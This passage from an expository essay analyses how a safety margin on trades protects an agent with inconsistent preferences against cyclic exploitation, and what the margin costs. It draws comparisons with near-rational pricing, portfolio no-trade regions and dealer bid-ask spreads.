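
With a $1 margin, the agent misses one good trade in ten but only 1 per cent of the gain, because those trades are the least valuable. The same margin loses a larger share of the gain where gains are smaller. If offers range from a $2 loss to a $2 gain, as they might in a market where sellers' prices are close together, the agent misses half the good trades and a quarter of the gain. A trader who makes a few cents on each deal would earn nothing with this margin.

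Random errors in judgement do not change the cost of the margin if offers are spread evenly. An agent that overestimates a swap by *e* behaves as if its margin were *m* − *e*, so its expected loss is ½ × *f* × (*m* − *e*)². This formula covers both the good trades it misses and the bad ones it accepts. If the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of *s*, the average loss is

½ × *f* × (*m*² + *s*²).

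The noise and the margin each cause a separate loss. The margin prevents some bad trades, but the good trades it blocks would have gained more than the bad ones would have lost.

If most offers are bad, however, a margin can pay for itself even without an exploiter. Suppose true gains have a normal distribution with an average of −$5 and a standard deviation of $10, and the agent's errors have a standard deviation of $3. A judged gain just above zero is then more likely to be a bad offer that the agent has overestimated than a good one. The best estimate of the true gain is a weighted average of the judged gain and the average offer:

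(100 × judged gain − 9 × $5) / 109.

This is positive only if the judged gain is above 45 cents, so a 45-cent margin gives the agent the highest expected gain.

### Improvements in small steps

Suppose a firm can improve a machine only by replacing its twenty parts one at a time, and each replacement is worth 90 cents more than it costs. With a $1 margin, the firm refuses the first replacement and never gets to the others, so it misses $18 in gains. On twenty independent offers from the earlier example, the same margin would have cost it only 50 cents in total on average. The low cost given by the quadratic formula depends on few offers having gains just below the margin, and here all of them do.

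The same thing can happen with regular payments. Suppose a cheaper electricity tariff saves 90 cents a month, or $18 over a twenty-month contract. A customer who applies a $1 margin to each month's saving will refuse the tariff, while one who applies the margin to the total saving will accept it.

The rule that stops an exploiter from leading the agent downhill in small steps also stops an honest trader from leading it uphill.

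The agent is stuck only if it must replace the parts one at a time. If it can replace two at once, each swap is worth $1.80, and ten swaps bring the full $18.

#### Bundling the steps

The agent could also ask for all twenty replacements in one deal, where the judged gain would be $18, far above the margin. But if the agent applies its margin to every swap in a bundle, to guard against exploiters who combine swaps, it will require a gain of more than $20 and refuse the bundle too, even though the offer is honest.

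The agent does better to compare what it has at the start with what it would have at the end. The improved machine is worth $18 more than the old one, so the agent accepts the bundle of trades that leads to it, applying the margin only once. It will not pay for a bundle that leads back to the start. For this to be safe, the margin must also cover any cycles that include the direct swap, and it must still grow with the quantity traded.

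#### Looking ahead

If nobody offers a bundle, the agent could accept the first step because it expects the others to follow. This is fairly safe when every step is a real improvement. If the offers end after seven steps, the agent still has $6.30 of the gain.

A route that starts with a loss is riskier. Suppose the first swap leaves the agent $5 worse off and the second is worth $23. Once the agent has made the first swap, an exploiter can charge almost $22 for the second. An agent with a $1 margin will accept and end up almost $4 worse off than when it started. An agent should therefore accept a losing step only if the other party has already committed to the price of the next step.

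An exploiter could also promise further improvements every time it offers a small swap. An agent that believed these promises would in effect have no margin. To limit the danger, the agent can allow itself a fixed number of exceptions, in which it accepts any swap with a positive net gain. If the margin is at least as large as the largest cycle mean, the agent's total payments are bounded, and each exception raises the bound by at most one margin. With a $1 margin, twenty exceptions let the agent collect the $18 and add at most $20 to its possible losses.

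#### Profiting from a stuck agent

Someone who can supply all twenty improvements at once can charge the agent almost $17 for them, because the agent will accept a trade that leaves it only a little over $1 better off. The supplier then keeps most of what the agent could have gained by taking each step itself.

The agent's current supplier can also exploit the margin. If other phone companies charge $20 a month, a company whose customer has a $1 monthly margin can charge up to $21 without losing the customer, an extra $12 a year. The limit on payments from swaps does not cover this loss, because the customer never accepts a swap. If all customers behave this way, the other companies can raise their prices too, since none of them gains customers by being slightly cheaper.

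A rival firm can gain an advantage over the agent without trading with it. If the rival accepts all twenty replacements, it will have the better machine and may be able to charge less for what it makes.

### Small private losses with larger effects

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen called behaviour near-rational if a person or firm loses very little by it compared with the best choice. A small deviation from the best choice causes a loss proportional to the square of the deviation, though its effect on other people can be proportional to the deviation itself.

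Suppose a firm has no production costs and sells 20 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. Its best price is $10, at which it sells 10 units and earns $100. If it charges $11, it sells 9 units and earns $99. The firm loses 1 per cent of its profit, but its sales fall by 10 per cent.

*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* applies the idea to the whole economy. In a fully classical economy, prices adjust when demand changes, and total output stays the same. But if some firms follow the near-rational policy of hiring more people and producing more when demand rises, changes in demand can make output fluctuate.

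A trading margin can have similar effects. In the example with offers between −$10 and $10, a $1 margin reduces the agent's gains by 1 per cent but blocks 10 per cent of its good trades. If its trading partners would have gained as much on average from the blocked trades as from the others, they lose 10 per cent of their gains. If both sides have a $1 margin, they can agree on a price only when the trade creates more than $2 of joint gain.

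The comparison with near-rational firms is less reassuring when improvements come in small steps. The firm that charges $11 is close to its best price, but the owner of the machine, who gives up only 90 cents at each refusal, remains $18 short of the best choice.

### Investors who wait before trading

Investors also pass up small improvements, because trading costs money. Suppose an investor wants to keep half of their wealth in shares. Changes in share prices move the proportion away from half, and correcting it costs a percentage of the amount traded. The best policy is to trade only when the proportion reaches the edge of a no-trade region around the target.

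Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, explain how wide the region should be. If its width is Δ, the loss from being away from the target is proportional to Δ². Trading costs are proportional to *λ*/Δ, where *λ* is the cost per dollar traded, because a narrow region requires more trading. The investor therefore minimises

*C*₁Δ² + *C*₂*λ*/Δ,

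where *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the investor and the market. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ³ = *C*₂*λ* / (2*C*₁).

The best width is therefore proportional to the cube root of the trading cost *λ*, and the total loss to *λ*^(2/3). If trading becomes eight times as expensive, the region becomes twice as wide and the loss four times as large. At the best width, the investor spends twice as much on trading as they lose by being away from the target. *Option Pricing and Hedging with Small Transaction Costs* (2012) reports the same two-to-one split.

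These losses can be very small. For an investor with a target of one half, a trading cost of 1 per cent and a relative risk aversion (a standard measure of how much someone dislikes risk) of 3, the formulas from Muhle-Karbe and colleagues give a no-trade region from about 43 to 57 per cent. If share returns have a standard deviation of 15 per cent a year, the total loss is equivalent to about $16 a year on $100,000.

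Constantinides (1986), in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs*, found that investors respond to high trading costs by trading much less often and in smaller amounts. Being somewhat away from their target portfolio does them little harm, so trading costs have only a second-order effect on the liquidity premium, the extra return that investors require from an asset that is expensive to trade. Shreve and Soner (1994), in *Optimal Investment and Consumption with Transaction Costs*, showed that both the investor's loss and the premium are of the order of the cost to the power of 2/3. Because this power is below 1, the premium rises infinitely steeply as the cost increases from zero, though the premium itself is small.

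More realistic assumptions can make the losses much larger. *Explaining the Magnitude of Liquidity Premia* (Lynch and Tan, 2002) starts with a standard model, in which a 2 per cent trading cost leads to a premium of only 0.079 per cent a year. It then adds predictable returns, shocks to the investor's wealth and trading costs that change over time. The premium was 1.56 per cent when Lynch and Tan estimated the relationships between these from American data, although they describe the estimates as very noisy. With other values, it reached 4.55 per cent, or 5.66 per cent for more risk-averse investors. These investors have stronger reasons to trade, so they lose more by waiting. An agent whose needs change often would also lose more from a wide margin.

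A flat trading margin is more like a flat fee per trade than a percentage cost. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) explains that with a flat fee, the number of trades is proportional to 1/Δ², because the investor returns all the way to the target each time. The best width is proportional to *λ*^(1/4) and the loss to *λ*^(1/2), where *λ* is now the fee.

Small departures from the best choice lose little, and this is true of trading margins too. But unlike an investor, who saves money by avoiding a trade, an agent that refuses a good trade because of its margin saves nothing. The investor also has consistent preferences and measures the distance to a fixed target, so small changes add up until a trade is worthwhile. An agent that compares each offer only with its current item never adds up the gains it has refused, so it gets stuck with that item.

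### Dealers who face better-informed customers

Share dealers also protect themselves by buying at one price, the bid, and selling at a higher one, the ask. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) studied a dealer whose customers include insiders who know what the share is worth and people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

In their example, a share is worth either $1 or $11. Suppose both values are equally likely, and customers without inside information buy or sell with equal probability at any price. If a share *α* of customers are insiders, the dealer breaks even at an ask price *A* for which

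*α* × (11 − *A*) = (1 − *α*) × (*A* − 6).

The left side is the expected loss to insiders, who buy only when the share is worth $11. The right side is the expected gain from everyone else, who buy a share worth $6 on average. The solution is an ask price of 6 + 5*α*, and the same reasoning gives a bid price of 6 − 5*α*. If 10 per cent of traders are insiders, the dealer sells at $6.50 and buys at $5.50.

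The gap is proportional to the share of insiders. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies that share by the difference between the two possible values. *Axiomatic Market Making* (Feys, 2026) derives a similar relationship from conditions on how a dealer should set prices, with an additional gap to cover the cost of holding shares.

A wide gap can drive away honest customers and leave the dealer with a higher proportion of insiders. In another version of the example, customers differ in how much they will pay. If 30 per cent of them are insiders and the share has only a one in five chance of being worth $11, the dealer cannot break even at any ask price and stops selling. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a closed market stays closed until the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way.

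An agent should likewise set a wider margin when more of the people it meets can take advantage of it. Exploiters differ from insiders in that they know more about the agent's inconsistencies, rather than more about the share.

But the dealer has a source of income that the agent lacks. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early description of the business, which says that a wider gap reduces losses to informed customers and increases profits from the rest. A trading margin usually has only the first effect, because nobody pays the agent for refusing a trade. The agent may benefit, though, if an honest seller knows about the margin and lowers the price to complete the sale.

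### Choosing the best margin

Let *q* be the share of offers that come from an exploiter. Suppose the honest offers range evenly from a $10 loss to a $10 gain and the agent judges them correctly. The exploiter uses the cycle with judged gains of $3, $4 and $2. It subsidises swaps where necessary, so it takes almost $3 − *m* per offer on average. For margins up to $3, the agent's expected loss per offer is

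(1 − *q*) × *m*²/40 + *q* × (3 − *m*).

Raising the margin by a cent reduces the exploiter's expected take by *q* cents per offer and costs about (1 − *q*) × *m*/20 cents in good trades. These amounts are equal when

*m* = 20*q* / (1 − *q*).

If this is more than $3, the agent should use $3, which is enough to stop the cycle. The table also shows a cycle with a mean gain of only 50 cents.

| Share of offers from the exploiter | $3 cycle: best margin | $3 cycle: loss per 1,000 offers without / with the margin | 50-cent cycle: best margin | 50-cent cycle: loss per 1,000 offers without / with the margin |
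|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.02 | $3.00 / $2.99 | $0.02 | $0.50 / $0.49 |
| 1% | $0.20 | $30.00 / $28.99 | $0.20 | $5.00 / $3.99 |
| 5% | $1.05 | $150.00 / $123.68 | $0.50 | $25.00 / $5.94 |
| 10% | $2.22 | $300.00 / $188.89 | $0.50 | $50.00 / $5.63 |
| 20% | $3.00 | $600.00 / $180.00 | $0.50 | $100.00 / $5.00 |

When very few offers come from an exploiter, the best margin is just above zero and makes almost no difference. It is above zero because the first cent of margin loses almost nothing in missed good trades. If no offers come from an exploiter, the best margin in this example is zero.

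Stopping the $3 cycle completely is worthwhile only if at least 13 per cent of offers come from the exploiter, but for the 50-cent cycle 2.4 per cent is enough. A 50-cent margin costs the agent only a quarter of a per cent of the gains from honest offers, so small cycles are much cheaper to stop than large ones.

If the exploiter profits from random errors instead of a stable cycle, the best margin is narrower relative to the size of the errors. When the errors have a standard deviation of $1 and the exploiter makes 10 per cent of the offers, the best margin is about 35 cents.

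Small steps can also change which margin is best. Suppose 5 per cent of offers come from an exploiter using the $3 cycle, and for every 1,000 offers the agent also gets one chance to make the twenty improvements worth 90 cents each. A margin of $1.05 would block those improvements and cost the agent another $18. Lowering the margin to just under 90 cents would allow them and increase the other losses by only about 56 cents.

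#### Different margins for different sources

The agent can do better if it knows where exploiters are likely to be. Suppose 250 of 1,000 offers come from strangers, including 50 from an exploiter, and the other 750 come from shops the agent knows are honest. The best single margin for all offers is $1.05, with an expected loss of $123.68. If the agent uses a $3 margin for strangers and no margin for the shops, it loses only $45.

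This assumes that the shops don't help complete the cycle. If one of them will exchange C for A for free, the agent accepts without requiring a margin. The exploiter can then leave that step to the shop and make almost $1 a lap from the other two trades. So the agent needs to use the wider margin for any item in a known cycle, whoever makes the offer.

#### Exploiters who choose how often to trade

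The share of offers from an exploiter may also depend on the margin. An exploiter that makes money on each offer has a reason to make more of them, so a low share may not stay low. A margin that reduces its profit from $3 to $2.80 per offer probably won't make it leave.

If each offer costs the exploiter 50 cents to find and deliver, a $2.50 margin removes all its profit from the $3 cycle. This margin costs the agent about 15.6 cents per honest offer, or 6.25 per cent of the available gain. That is less than the agent would lose with the best narrower margin if the exploiter would otherwise make more than about one offer for every 15 honest ones. If offers cost the exploiter almost nothing, as they might online, the agent needs a margin close to $3 to keep the exploiter away.
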